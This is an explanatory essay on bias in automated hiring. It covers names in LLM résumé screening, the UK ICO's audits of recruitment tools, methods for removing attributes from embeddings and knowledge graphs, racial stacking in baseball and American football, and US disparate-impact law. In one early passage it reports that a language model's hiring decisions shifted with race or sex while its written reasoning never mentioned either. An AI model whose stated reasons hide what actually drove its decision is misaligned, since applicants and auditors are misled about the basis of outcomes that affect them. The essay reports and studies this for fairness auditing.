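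The disagreement makes it hard to predict how a name will affect a given hiring system's decisions, but no harder to judge the effect. With work experience, an auditor has to decide how much influence is reasonable, whereas a name should make no difference between otherwise identical applications, so a gap in either direction is unwanted.

Asking a model to explain itself is a poor way to find such a gap. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model mentioned neither in its written reasoning for any of them. Telling a model to ignore names may not work either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese corporate setting. All five favoured women, mainly because they inferred sex from the name, and they continued to do so when explicitly told to disregard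 name and gender.

### What the UK regulator found

Some recruitment tools deliberately draw inferences from names. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that several providers predicted applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and added the predictions to the applicants' records, in many cases without their knowledge.

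Most of these providers made these predictions to check their tools for bias without asking applicants about themselves. The ICO concluded that the predictions were not accurate enough for this. They worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and could not cover protected characteristics such as disability. A tool could therefore discriminate against a smaller group without the check revealing it. Under UK law, a deliberate guess about someone's ethnicity also counts as sensitive personal data, which a company needs a specific legal basis to process.

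One provider built a large database from public profiles and let recruiters filter candidates by inferred gender and ethnicity, rather than using its guesses to look for bias. Recruiters could then exclude people based on their names, and the ICO considered the practice unlikely to be fair or lawful.

The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. ICO (2024) told providers that had guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names to collect accurate information from the applicants instead. They could do this with an optional survey after the recruitment process, kept separate from the decision. An auditor could then check for bias by sex or ethnicity without giving the screening tool that information or the name. But people can decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who don't.

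The ICO followed up in March 2026 with *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers and was not an audit. It concludes that many employers probably let software make decisions about applicants without meaningful human involvement, and that they should monitor more for bias. By then, 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). A person who reviews each decision might notice that a tool keeps rejecting applicants with similar names, although the correspondence studies suggest that some reviewers would share that bias.

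### What remains after someone deletes the name

Some providers the ICO audited relied on removing demographic details and proxies from the data instead of measuring bias. Deleting names stops a program from using them, but other details can reveal the same demographic characteristics.

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), Maria De-Arteaga, Alexey Romanov and colleagues collected nearly 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict occupation from the text, once with the full text and once with first names and gendered pronouns deleted. In both cases, the classifiers were worse at recognising women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. Deleting the names and pronouns made these gaps smaller but did not eliminate them. The remaining words still differed enough between men's and women's biographies for a program to predict a person's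 sex better than chance.

Résumés have the same problem. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* reviews evidence that employers may infer sex from other signals in an anonymous application, the richest being the writing. In Keita and colleagues' smaller test, deleting the name, title and pronouns would not have removed the part of the salary gap that came from the descriptions. But they wrote those descriptions to match stereotypes, so real résumés may contain weaker signals.

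Karvonen and Marks tested a detail that an employer might want to keep. They added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach, so this result alone would not prove that the models were reacting to race. But most of the gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using entirely different texts.

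A knowledge graph often still contains evidence of a person's sex after their given name is removed. Suppose an engineer deletes Mary Earps's given name and gender from Wikidata. The graph still records that she played for the England women's national football team, which reveals her sex more reliably than "Mary" does. Deleting the team as well would remove excellent evidence that she is a footballer.

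### Removing an attribute from the embeddings

An engineer can also try to remove an attribute from the finished embeddings instead of deleting facts one by one. Avishek Bose and William Hamilton proposed a way to do this in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (2019). One program, the filter, alters each person's list of numbers, and a second program predicts the person's gender from the altered list. The engineer trains the two against each other until the second does little better than guessing, while also training the filter to preserve the information needed for the embedding's main task.

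Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings* that earlier debiasing methods made training at least eight times slower and considerably reduced accuracy. Their own method trains every embedding to be neutral towards attributes such as gender from the start. Users can then add an attribute back for predictions where it is legitimate. Training took only slightly longer than usual, and the embeddings were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. A user could apply this method to permit sport but not given name, or the reverse, though someone would still have to decide which attributes the embeddings should be neutral towards.

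Other results are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, from October 2025, compares seven fairness methods with an ordinary model on Wikidata and two other knowledge graphs. The models, called graph neural networks, predict a person's occupation from their attributes and their links to other people. For Wikidata, the task is to tell politicians from everyone else, and the protected attribute is gender. For YAGO, another public knowledge graph, it is to tell people in politics or education from those in arts or entertainment, and the protected attribute is whether someone has a Western nationality. These are some of the results with one common type of network:

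| Graph | Method | Accuracy | Gap in predicted rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | None | 67.1% | 2.0 |
| Wikidata | FairGNN | 66.5% | 0.2 |
| Wikidata | FairSIN | 73.0% | 21.1 |
| YAGO | None | 69.9% | 24.4 |
| YAGO | FairGNN | 66.5% | 18.8 |
| YAGO | FairDrop | 61.6% | 12.5 |

FairGNN trains two programs against each other, much as Bose and Hamilton did. On Wikidata it seems to remove almost the whole gap while losing less than one point of accuracy, but both it and the ordinary model were probably calling nearly everyone a politician. About 67% of the labelled people were politicians, so a program that called everyone a politician would be right 67% of the time and have no gap. FairSIN, which is supposed to neutralise gender, had a much larger gap but was also more accurate. Among the labelled people, 77% of the men and 21% of the women were politicians, a difference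 of 56 points, which is far larger than the gap in even FairSIN's predictions. FairSIN's gap may be larger than FairGNN's because it correctly identified some of the people who were not politicians.

YAGO is a better test because the two groups hardly differed in occupation. About 49% of people with Western nationalities worked in politics or education, compared with 47% of the others. The ordinary model turned this 2-point difference into a 24-point gap, so most of the gap came from the model. FairDrop, which deletes some links between people, halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 8 points, or about one extra wrong answer for every 12 people when the graph is used to complete missing facts.

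The benchmark did not test given names, which would be harder to remove than gender or a two-way split of nationalities. A graph can contain thousands of names, many shared by only a few people, so the second program would have too few examples of each to learn from. An engineer could group the names by the sex or origin they suggest, but that means guessing people's characteristics from their names, as the recruitment tools did.

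Karvonen and Marks's method for language models avoids some of this difficulty because it targets what the name reveals instead of the name. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks calculated the average list for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the direction from one average to the other, after some rescaling. They then edited every list *v* as the model worked:

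*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it. After the edit, *v*′ · *u* = *b* for every applicant, so they are all at the midpoint along *u*. The researchers did the same for gender.

This edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It removes only one direction for each attribute, so a model might still represent race or gender in some other way. The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer who rents a model from a company like OpenAI usually doesn't have.

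## Sport and playing position: attributes that restate the job or carry past discrimination

Keidar and colleagues attributed the high score for playing position to its "direct relation to profession". That description fits goalkeeping, but it would also fit a pilot's licence, and it doesn't explain why players end up in one position rather than another. In American sport, race has often been part of the reason.

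### How an attribute can relate to a job

Some attributes restate the job. Anyone who keeps goal for a professional football club is a footballer, so the position adds detail to the profession and is not separate evidence for it. Other attributes qualify a person for a job. An airline cannot lawfully put someone without a commercial pilot's licence in charge of a plane, though many people who hold one do something else for a living. Other attributes are only correlated with a job. A Brazilian birthplace makes it more likely that someone in Wikidata is a footballer, but being born in Brazil is neither part of the work nor a requirement for it.

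An auditor can tell these apart by imagining the person without the attribute. If Mary Earps played in no position, she would not be a footballer. A pilot who lost her licence would still know how to fly but would have to stop working. A Brazilian striker could have been born in Portugal and still be a striker.

Sport identifies a person's job less precisely than playing position does. Coaches, referees and commentators also have a sport, so "association football" often identifies someone's field rather than their profession. This may be one reason sport scored well below position in the 2021 audit.

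Whether a playing position is relevant also depends on the job. Goalkeeping experience is a qualification for a job as a club's goalkeeper, but not as its accountant.

### Who has a recorded position

Wikidata's editors usually enter a playing position because they already know someone is an athlete. Niels Bohr kept goal for a Copenhagen club as a young man, but few physicists have sporting careers notable enough for an encyclopedia. Any recorded position is therefore strong evidence that a person is an athlete.

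Suppose a graph contains 300 athletes and 700 other people, and editors have recorded a position for 240 of the athletes and 7 of the others. Athletes then make up 97% of the people with a recorded position (240 of 247) and 8% of those without one (60 of 753), a difference of 89 percentage points. The difference would be just as large if editors had recorded only that each of the 247 people had a position, without naming it.

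Comparing goalkeepers only with people who have another position on record would remove this effect, but probably not the whole score, because goalkeepers don't play basketball. An auditor could also count how often editors fill in the field for each profession and check whether they do so less often for women.

Machine learning researchers call the underlying problem label leakage. It occurs when the data used for a prediction include the answer, or something that exists only because someone already knew the answer. For example, a program that predicts which patients have pneumonia will seem very accurate if its data include prescriptions for pneumonia, but doctors write those after making the diagnosis. The link between prescription and disease is real, but it doesn't help a doctor who has not yet diagnosed the patient.

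Position has the same weakness. If a person's occupation is missing from the graph, their position is probably missing too, because an editor who knew one would usually have entered both. Suppose a classifier is correct for 95% of people with a recorded position and 50% of everyone else. If half the people in the test have a recorded position, its accuracy will be 72.5%. If only a tenth of the people whose occupation is really missing have a recorded position, its accuracy for them will be only 54.5%.

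Leakage is a reason to doubt a system's measured accuracy, not its fairness. A practitioner could agree with Keidar and colleagues that position is a fair basis for identifying footballers and still leave it out of a test to see how well the system performs without it.

### Stacking in baseball and American football

A position can be part of someone's job and still reflect discrimination in how coaches assigned it. Sociologists call the sorting of players into positions by race or ethnicity "stacking". In *Racial Segregation in American Sport* (1970), John Loy and Joseph McElvogue counted major league baseball players from 1956 to 1967, when 19.5% of all players were Black. Pavitt (2020), in *Major League Player Ethnicity, Participation, and Fielding Position, 1946-2018*, gives their results:

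| Position | Share of players who were Black |
|---|---|
| Catcher | 5.6% |
| Shortstop | 9.3% |
| Second base | 10.3% |
| Third base | 18.0% |
| First base | 19.4% |
| Outfield | 32.1% |

Catchers, shortstops and second basemen play near the centre of the action and have to coordinate with teammates, while outfielders stand far from the batter and mostly work alone.

Pavitt extended the record to 2018, using games played. Black players' share of games peaked at about 25% between 1970 and 1985 and had fallen to about 10% by 2013. Those who remained were still mainly outfielders, and in 2020 the major leagues had no African American catcher. Hispanic players became infielders. In 2018 they played just over a third of all games, but as many infield games as white players did.

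American football shows a similar division. In *The Paradox of Integration*, Marquez-Velarde, Grashow and colleagues (2023) analysed 20,357 players in the National Football League (NFL) from 1960 to 2020, a period in which the league went from mostly white to mostly Black. *Examining Race Trends in the NFL*, a summary by the Football Players Health Study, the research programme behind the paper, reports that five positions also went from mostly white to mostly Black: defensive back, defensive line, linebacker, running back and wide receiver. Quarterbacks, who direct the attack, stayed mostly white, as did kickers and punters.

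Injury risk also differs by position. Marquez-Velarde and colleagues cite a four-season study in which wide receivers, linebackers and safeties (a type of defensive back) reported more than 400 injuries, compared with 73 for quarterbacks and 27 for kickers. Teams field several of these players for every quarterback, so the counts exaggerate the difference in risk per player.

The pattern also appears outside the NFL's best-known positions. *Racial Stacking Among Special Teams Units in American College Football*, which covers all twelve teams in one college conference from 2016 to 2018, reports stacking among the players who handle kicks and punts. In a University of Colorado thesis on English football's Premier League, Boykoff found that Black players got a smaller share of the minutes in their positions than would be expected from their numbers.

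The NFL data end in 2020, and who plays quarterback has continued to change. In February 2023, both starting quarterbacks in the Super Bowl were Black for the first time.

### Why players end up in different positions

The simplest explanation is that managers were prejudiced and thought Black players unsuited to positions that seemed to require intelligence or leadership. Pavitt describes a 1983 study by the sociologist N. Guppy, who followed baseball players between 1958 and 1973. Five years later, 47% of Black infielders had moved to the outfield, compared with 26% of white infielders. Moves from outfield to infield were more common among white players, at 16% against 7%. Guppy found no difference between Black and white infielders in batting average, runs scored or fielding average, and concluded that only discrimination could explain the moves. Pavitt objects that teams move players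 mainly because of their defensive skill, which these statistics barely measure.

Another explanation is that poor families cannot afford the coaching and equipment that young pitchers, catchers and infielders may need. Pavitt thinks the success of Hispanic players as infielders and catchers contradicts this. Evidence from football also counts against it. In The Society Pages' *Race and Social Class in College Football Positions* (2019), the sociologist Kyle Siler reports that Black quarterbacks come from poorer backgrounds than Black running backs, although quarterbacks should need more coaching.

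Body size may matter too. One study found that Black baseball players were larger on average than white players, which suits the outfield, and that Hispanic players were smaller, which suits the middle of the infield. But size alone doesn't explain why few pitchers are Black, since pitchers are at least as big as other players. In another study, accounting for speed and hitting power reduced the influence of ethnicity on position but didn't eliminate it.

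Pavitt thinks role models are the best overall explanation, though he does not rule out racism. Young Black players admired Henry Aaron and Willie Mays, who were outfielders, and young Hispanic players admired the shortstop Luis Aparicio. Role models could explain which position a child takes up, but not easily why Black infielders moved to the outfield after reaching the major leagues. Earlier discrimination could also have lasting effects through role models. If managers in the 1950s kept Black players out of the infield, a boy choosing a hero in 1965 had few Black infielders to choose from, even if nobody told him where to play.

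American football has more direct evidence that coaches steered players. Marquez-Velarde and colleagues cite research showing that Black quarterbacks were more likely than white ones to change position between high school and college, while white running backs were more likely to do so than Black ones. Coaches who know little about a new recruit may rely on what players in that position usually look like, which would produce both results. Warren Moon, a Black quarterback in the Hall of Fame, wrote that coaches at every level had tried to move him to another position.

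Tony Dungy, who later became a head coach, recalls a similar experience in *Does Race Remain a Factor in the Evaluation of NFL Quarterbacks*, an article on the league's website. He heard that a college quarterback with his skills should become a defensive back, but he says this no longer happens. Andscape's *The NFL's Racial Divide* attributes today's line-ups as much to wider social factors as to teams' habit of sticking with what has worked.

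There is good evidence that stacking exists, but weaker evidence on how much each cause contributes to it. Even a modest contribution from prejudice matters to an auditor if the system uses playing position to decide something valuable.

### Predictions that stacking can distort

Stacking does no harm when a system predicts only that someone is an American football player, because the prediction is the same for quarterbacks and running backs, regardless of how coaches assigned players to those positions.

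Quarterbacks are the best-paid players, and DeHaan reports in *Research Identifies 'Paradox of Integration' in NFL* that white players still dominate the highest-paying roles. A program that estimated salaries from position could be accurate for every group but would still give Black players lower estimates on average. That may be acceptable for filling in a missing salary. It is more worrying if a team uses the estimates to make offers, because a player whom coaches wrongly moved away from quarterback would lose money.

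A program that looks for future leaders could make the same mistake if it favours candidates who have played quarterback, because coaches gave white players that opportunity more often. Many baseball managers used to be catchers, a position few Black players have held, so a program that predicted coaching careers from playing position would rate few Black players highly.

Asking about sport can be suspect when the job is not in sport. *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases* (Hersch and Bullock, 2014) describes how Sears, Roebuck & Co., an American retailer, asked applicants for sales jobs whether they had ever played football on a team, boxed or wrestled. The questions contributed to a "vigor" score. The court that heard a sex discrimination case against Sears found no credible evidence that the score had ever kept a woman out of a sales job. But selling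 appliances does not involve playing football, and far more men than women have played it.

### Tainted variables

A tainted variable is an attribute that looks job-relevant but was shaped by discrimination. If an analyst controls for one, the discrimination can disappear from the results.

Imagine a league with 100 players from each of two groups. It has places for 40 quarterbacks, who earn $6 million each, while everyone else earns $2 million. Each group has 20 players who would be among the 40 best quarterbacks, but coaches favour group 1:

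| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterbacks at $6 million | 30 | 10 |
| Other players at $2 million | 70 | 90 |
| Average pay | $3.2 million | $2.4 million |

The whole gap of $0.8 million comes from biased assignment to positions. If coaches had chosen the best 40 quarterbacks, both groups would have averaged $2.8 million. An analyst who compared only players in the same position would report no discrimination, because those players earn exactly the same.

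Now suppose that coaches chose quarterbacks on merit, and that the best 40 were 30 players from group 1 and 10 from group 2. The two leagues would have identical pay records, so no analysis of those records alone could distinguish them.

American courts have faced this problem most often in disputes over academic rank. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit considered the pay of women doctors who taught at the university's medical school. The university's experts wanted to account for rank (assistant, associate or full professor) because it partly reflects differences in productivity that are hard to measure. The women replied that if promotions had favoured men, accounting for rank would conceal the discrimination.

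The court kept rank in the analysis. The trial judge had found that promotions were based on merit, and the women had dropped their claim of discrimination in promotions before the trial. But if the university wanted to add other measures of productivity, it had to show that they were relevant and that sex discrimination had not tainted them.

Other courts have examined how people came to have an attribute. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for American judges, calls this question a recurring theme in discrimination cases. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York*, the university showed that neither initial rank nor promotion had involved discrimination, so the court accepted rank as a proper variable. In *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018), the court approved an analysis that left out two variables because gender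 bias might have tainted them. An attribute can therefore be acceptable at one institution but not at another, depending on how people there obtained it.

### Accounting for too little or too much

Leaving out a legitimate attribute can lead an analyst to find discrimination where there is none, an error known as omitted variable bias. If the league in the example had assigned positions on merit, an analyst who ignored position would wrongly conclude that clubs paid group 2 less for the same work.

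An omitted attribute can cause this error only if it affects the outcome and differs between the groups. Hersch and Bullock argue that courts often forget the second condition. The federal agency that sued Sears presented a statistical analysis in which women were less likely to get sales jobs even after it adjusted for age, education and several kinds of experience. The court gave the analysis less weight because it left out qualities such as assertiveness and friendliness, but did not require Sears to prove that these differed between men and women. In *Sobel*, by contrast, the Second Circuit required the employer to show that including a missing factor would have reduced the gap.

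Hersch and Bullock examined 78 published employment discrimination cases and found that plaintiffs were much less likely to win when the court accepted a common criticism of their statistics, such as an omitted variable.

The opposite error is included variable bias. *Brief of Ian Ayres as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Ayres, 2014), submitted to the US Supreme Court, illustrates it with Duke Power, an employer that required a high school diploma for certain jobs. If the jobs do not need a diploma, comparing only applicants who have one would hide the requirement's effect on Black applicants, who were less likely to have finished high school. Ayres points out that if accounting for the diploma shrinks the racial gap, this helps the applicants' case, because it shows how much of the gap the unjustified requirement caused.

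Jung and colleagues also give the example of redlining in the United States, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared only borrowers in the same neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders discriminated by choosing which neighbourhoods to refuse.

They also measured the problem in 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. That ratio fell to 1.2 after adjusting for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk, but the gap was substantially larger after adjusting only for the estimated chance that a person had a weapon. Some of the recorded details evidently helped explain whom officers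 frisked without justifying the frisks.

To check which result to believe, Jung and colleagues created artificial data with a known answer. In it, officers never considered race directly, but their decisions did not follow the risk of a weapon closely. The true ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. An analysis that accounted for everything showed almost no difference, while the method based on risk gave ratios close to the true ones.

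Playing position can cause the same error as those details. It helps explain players' pay, but it justifies that pay only to the extent that it reflects what they could contribute. Coaches may have prevented some players from showing what they could contribute.

### Who is responsible for earlier decisions

Employers have a reasonable objection to leaving out every attribute that may carry past discrimination. A professional club signs adults whose school coaches chose their positions years before. If the club pays all quarterbacks alike, analysts who ignore position will attribute to the club a pay gap that came from those coaches' choices. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) describes a similar dispute over academic pay. Some analysts leave out rank because including it can hide part of the effect of gender. Dean and Clifton reply that analysts who leave it out can attribute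 the pay gap to the wrong cause.

This objection is convincing on whether the club discriminated in setting pay, but it doesn't show that the resulting pay gap is fair. A league that wanted to narrow the gap would have good reason to change how young players get their positions, even if no club had broken the law.

The objection also fails if the employer made the earlier decisions. According to the National Academies, the company in *James v. Stockham Valves* (1977) argued that skill, not race, determined its workers' jobs and wages. The appeals court rejected this argument as circular. Workers' lack of a skill is a poor defence of a company's wages if the company decides who gets the chance to learn that skill.

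The fact that an earlier decision was lawful at the time does not always protect an employer. Federal law on employment discrimination did not cover universities until 1972, but the Second Circuit held that if Yeshiva University had underpaid women before then, it could not continue to do so afterwards. Equal percentage raises would still have left the women behind.

An auditor can avoid choosing between these views by reporting the pay gap with and without adjusting for position, and then separately testing for bias in how positions were assigned. In the invented league, the auditor would find no pay gap within positions, an overall gap of $0.8 million and a clear bias in who became a quarterback. With all three results, the auditor would look to the coaches for the source of the bias rather than to whoever set the salaries, as the overall pay gap alone would suggest.

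### Evidence about how positions are assigned

The best test would follow players who started in the same position with similar measured abilities and see which of them later changed position. Guppy's baseball study did part of this but lacked good measures of defensive skill. For quarterbacks, useful measures might include passing accuracy, speed and decisions under pressure. Coaches' ratings would be less useful because they may reflect the bias under investigation. Marquez-Velarde and colleagues cite research in which draft experts routinely rated Black quarterbacks lower than white ones on leadership, intelligence and decision-making.

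It also matters who wanted the change. A quarterback who asks to become a receiver is in a different situation from one whose coach gives him no choice. Interviews can help establish who wanted the move, though a player may request it because he expects the coach to bench him otherwise.

Another approach, the outcome test, compares how well the people who were selected perform. If Black quarterbacks in the league perform better on average than white ones, coaches may have held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues use bank loans to explain why this test can mislead. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who is at least 90% likely to repay, and the white applicants who qualify have a 95% chance of repaying while the Black applicants who qualify have a 99% chance. Black borrowers will repay more often, although the bank applied the same rule to everyone. A higher average among Black quarterbacks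 could arise in the same way, so an auditor should look at players close to the cut-off, including those whom coaches moved to other positions.

Wikidata records the position a player is known for but seldom the one a coach moved them from, so an auditor looking for evidence of such moves would need records from schools, colleges and clubs.

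## How employment law and hiring audits ask for proof of job-relatedness

An employer can usually explain why a sport or an unbroken employment record might matter for a job. But since 1971, American law has required employers to prove that a requirement is related to the job if it excludes one group much more than another. In June 2026, the Justice Department argued that this burden of proof should be very light.

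### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black workers at a North Carolina power station challenged the company's requirements, including a high school diploma and a general intelligence test, for all but its lowest-paid jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma requirement were still doing those jobs satisfactorily.

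The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The ruling established liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on paper disadvantages one protected group more than another.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Court made such claims harder to win. Workers had to identify the specific practice behind a disparity, and they also had to persuade the court that the employer's justification for it was inadequate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 left the first rule in place but moved the second burden to the employer. A claim now has three steps, which even the government lawyers who want to narrow the law set out in the same way in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of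 Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker demonstrates that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

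The words "for the position in question" mean that it isn't enough to claim an attribute is relevant to work in general. But the Act doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", and most of the current dispute is about how strict those requirements are.

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled against height and weight requirements that sounded relevant to the job. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state said guards needed to be strong but offered no evidence linking height and weight to the strength the job required. The Court replied that if strength mattered, the state could test applicants for it directly.

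### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which explain how employers can check and defend their hiring tests. One of the agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Guidelines cover any procedure used to choose employees, including interviews and application forms.

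Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews 100 of the men and 54 of the women:

men's selection rate = 100/200 = 0.50

women's selection rate = 54/150 = 0.36

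impact ratio = 0.36/0.50 = 0.72

The ratio is below 0.80, so the employer should be ready to show that its selection method is job-related. It would have had to interview 60 women to reach 0.80.

The rule is only a rough guide, and the Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer interviews 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance, and interviewing one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80. If a large employer interviews 50% of 50,000 men and 45% of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and about 2,500 fewer women get an interview than if they were interviewed at the men's rate.

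The ratio can also look reassuring when nearly everyone passes. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check, the impact ratio is 0.92, even though women are five times as likely to fail.

Like demographic parity distance, the impact ratio doesn't show whether the reason for a difference is legitimate. Under the Guidelines, an employer with a low ratio can still keep the procedure if it has evidence that the procedure is job-related, or it can switch to one that has less impact.

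### Criterion, content and construct validation

Validation means gathering evidence that a selection criterion measures or predicts performance in a particular job. The Guidelines recognise three kinds.

Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores on the selection procedure predict performance on important parts of the job. An employer might test 200 applicants, hire them regardless of their scores, and compare the scores with their performance a year later. Since few employers want to hire people who did badly on a test, many test their current staff instead. But current staff have already passed an earlier selection process, so the correlation between scores and performance may be different among them than among applicants.

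The usual measure is the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 0 if scores and performance have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Under the Guidelines, the correlation should generally be significant at the 5% level. That takes a correlation of about 0.28 with 50 employees, but only 0.09 with 500. At 0.09, the scores account for less than 1% of the variation in performance (*r*²). The Guidelines therefore call for close review of a procedure that has a low correlation in a large sample and a large adverse impact.

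Content validation shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the job. A football club could ask candidates to keep goal in a practice match, and a publisher could ask copy editors to correct a page. This is often the easiest kind of evidence to understand, because anyone who knows the job can compare it with the test. The Guidelines don't accept it for broad traits such as intelligence or leadership, because a test of such a trait is not a sample of the work.

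For such traits, an employer can try construct validation, which requires showing that the procedure measures the trait and that the trait matters for success in the job. An airline that uses a puzzle test to assess spatial reasoning would need evidence on both points. According to the Guidelines, this takes a series of studies and a great deal of effort.

Playing position can meet the content-validity test for some jobs, such as goalkeeper, because having played in goal is experience of the work. A given name is not a sample of any work and does not measure an ability. It could still pass a crude criterion-related test, because the sex, age and class that people infer from names can correlate with performance ratings. But under Title VII, as amended by the 1991 Act, business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, so an employer who used names to infer race could not justify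 it by showing that it improved predictions.

### Jared and high school lacrosse

The best-known example of a hiring program with irrelevant predictors appears to have been first reported in Dave Gershgorn's *Companies are on the hook if their hiring algorithms are biased*, published by the news site Quartz in October 2018. Gershgorn's source was Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer whose client was considering a résumé-screening program. Girouard said an audit found that the two factors most indicative of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. The client did not use the program.

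The article names neither the client nor the company that made the program, and the audit is not public, so outsiders can't check how many employees the program learned from, how it measured their performance, or how strong the correlations were. Articles and academic papers have since repeated the story many times, but they add no evidence beyond what one lawyer told one reporter. The story illustrates the problem well, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

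The story is believable because a program that searches through many attributes will often find a meaningless one. Suppose it learns from 600 employees, of whom 20% have top ratings, and 100 different first names each belong to three of these employees. If names have nothing to do with performance, the chance that all three bearers of a particular name have top ratings is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 names is about

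1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So the program will more often than not find a name that seems to guarantee success. The Guidelines warned in 1978 that employers overestimate validity when they study many predictors and rely on the few that did best. The Guidelines recommend a large sample or cross-validation, which means testing the predictor on people whose data weren't used to choose it. Checking three new employees named Jared would probably be enough to show that the name doesn't guarantee success.

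Cross-validation might not rule out lacrosse as a predictor of sales. Suppose a sales manager gives the best territories to people from schools like the manager's own, where many pupils play lacrosse. A good territory brings in $1.2 million a year and a poor one $0.8 million, whoever works there. If 75% of the lacrosse players and 25% of the others have good territories, the players will average $1.1 million in sales and the others $0.9 million. The same gap will appear the next year and in other samples from the company, even though playing lacrosse does not help anyone sell more.

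The sales figures in this example are tainted in the same way as playing positions that biased coaches assigned. Managers' ratings can have the same flaw if managers prefer people who share their background. A larger sample would only measure the preference more precisely.

A job analysis starts from the work instead of the data. An analyst observes and interviews the people who do the job, lists their important tasks, and works out what knowledge and abilities those tasks require. Under the Guidelines, an employer is expected to study the job in a way like this before validating anything. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study partly because it did not analyze the skills the jobs needed. The study compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers, and nobody could tell what the supervisors had based the rankings on.

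For the sales job, an analyst might find that people have to approach strangers, explain a product and work closely with a delivery team. The analyst might also find that territories differ, which would make comparing raw sales unfair. Lacrosse could then count as indirect evidence of teamwork, but so could singing in a choir or working in a restaurant kitchen. The employer would do better to test teamwork directly with a group exercise, as Alabama could have done with strength. None of the job's tasks would give the employer a reason to consider whether an applicant is named Jared.

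In this case, the sport is almost as hard to defend as the name. Many people in Wikidata play or coach their recorded sport for a living, but lacrosse on a résumé for an office job is a hobby that tends to indicate which school the applicant could attend.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. In February 2026, the chair of the EEOC asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The office answered on 9 June that they were not, and that the Guidelines were unlawful.

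The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection as a ban on intentional discrimination, so a law does not violate it merely by affecting one race more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers towards intentional discrimination, because the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to adjust hiring until the numbers balance across groups. It adds that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so nearly every employer feels this pressure.

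Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against those who passed, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law was constitutional. He suggested that it might survive as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent.

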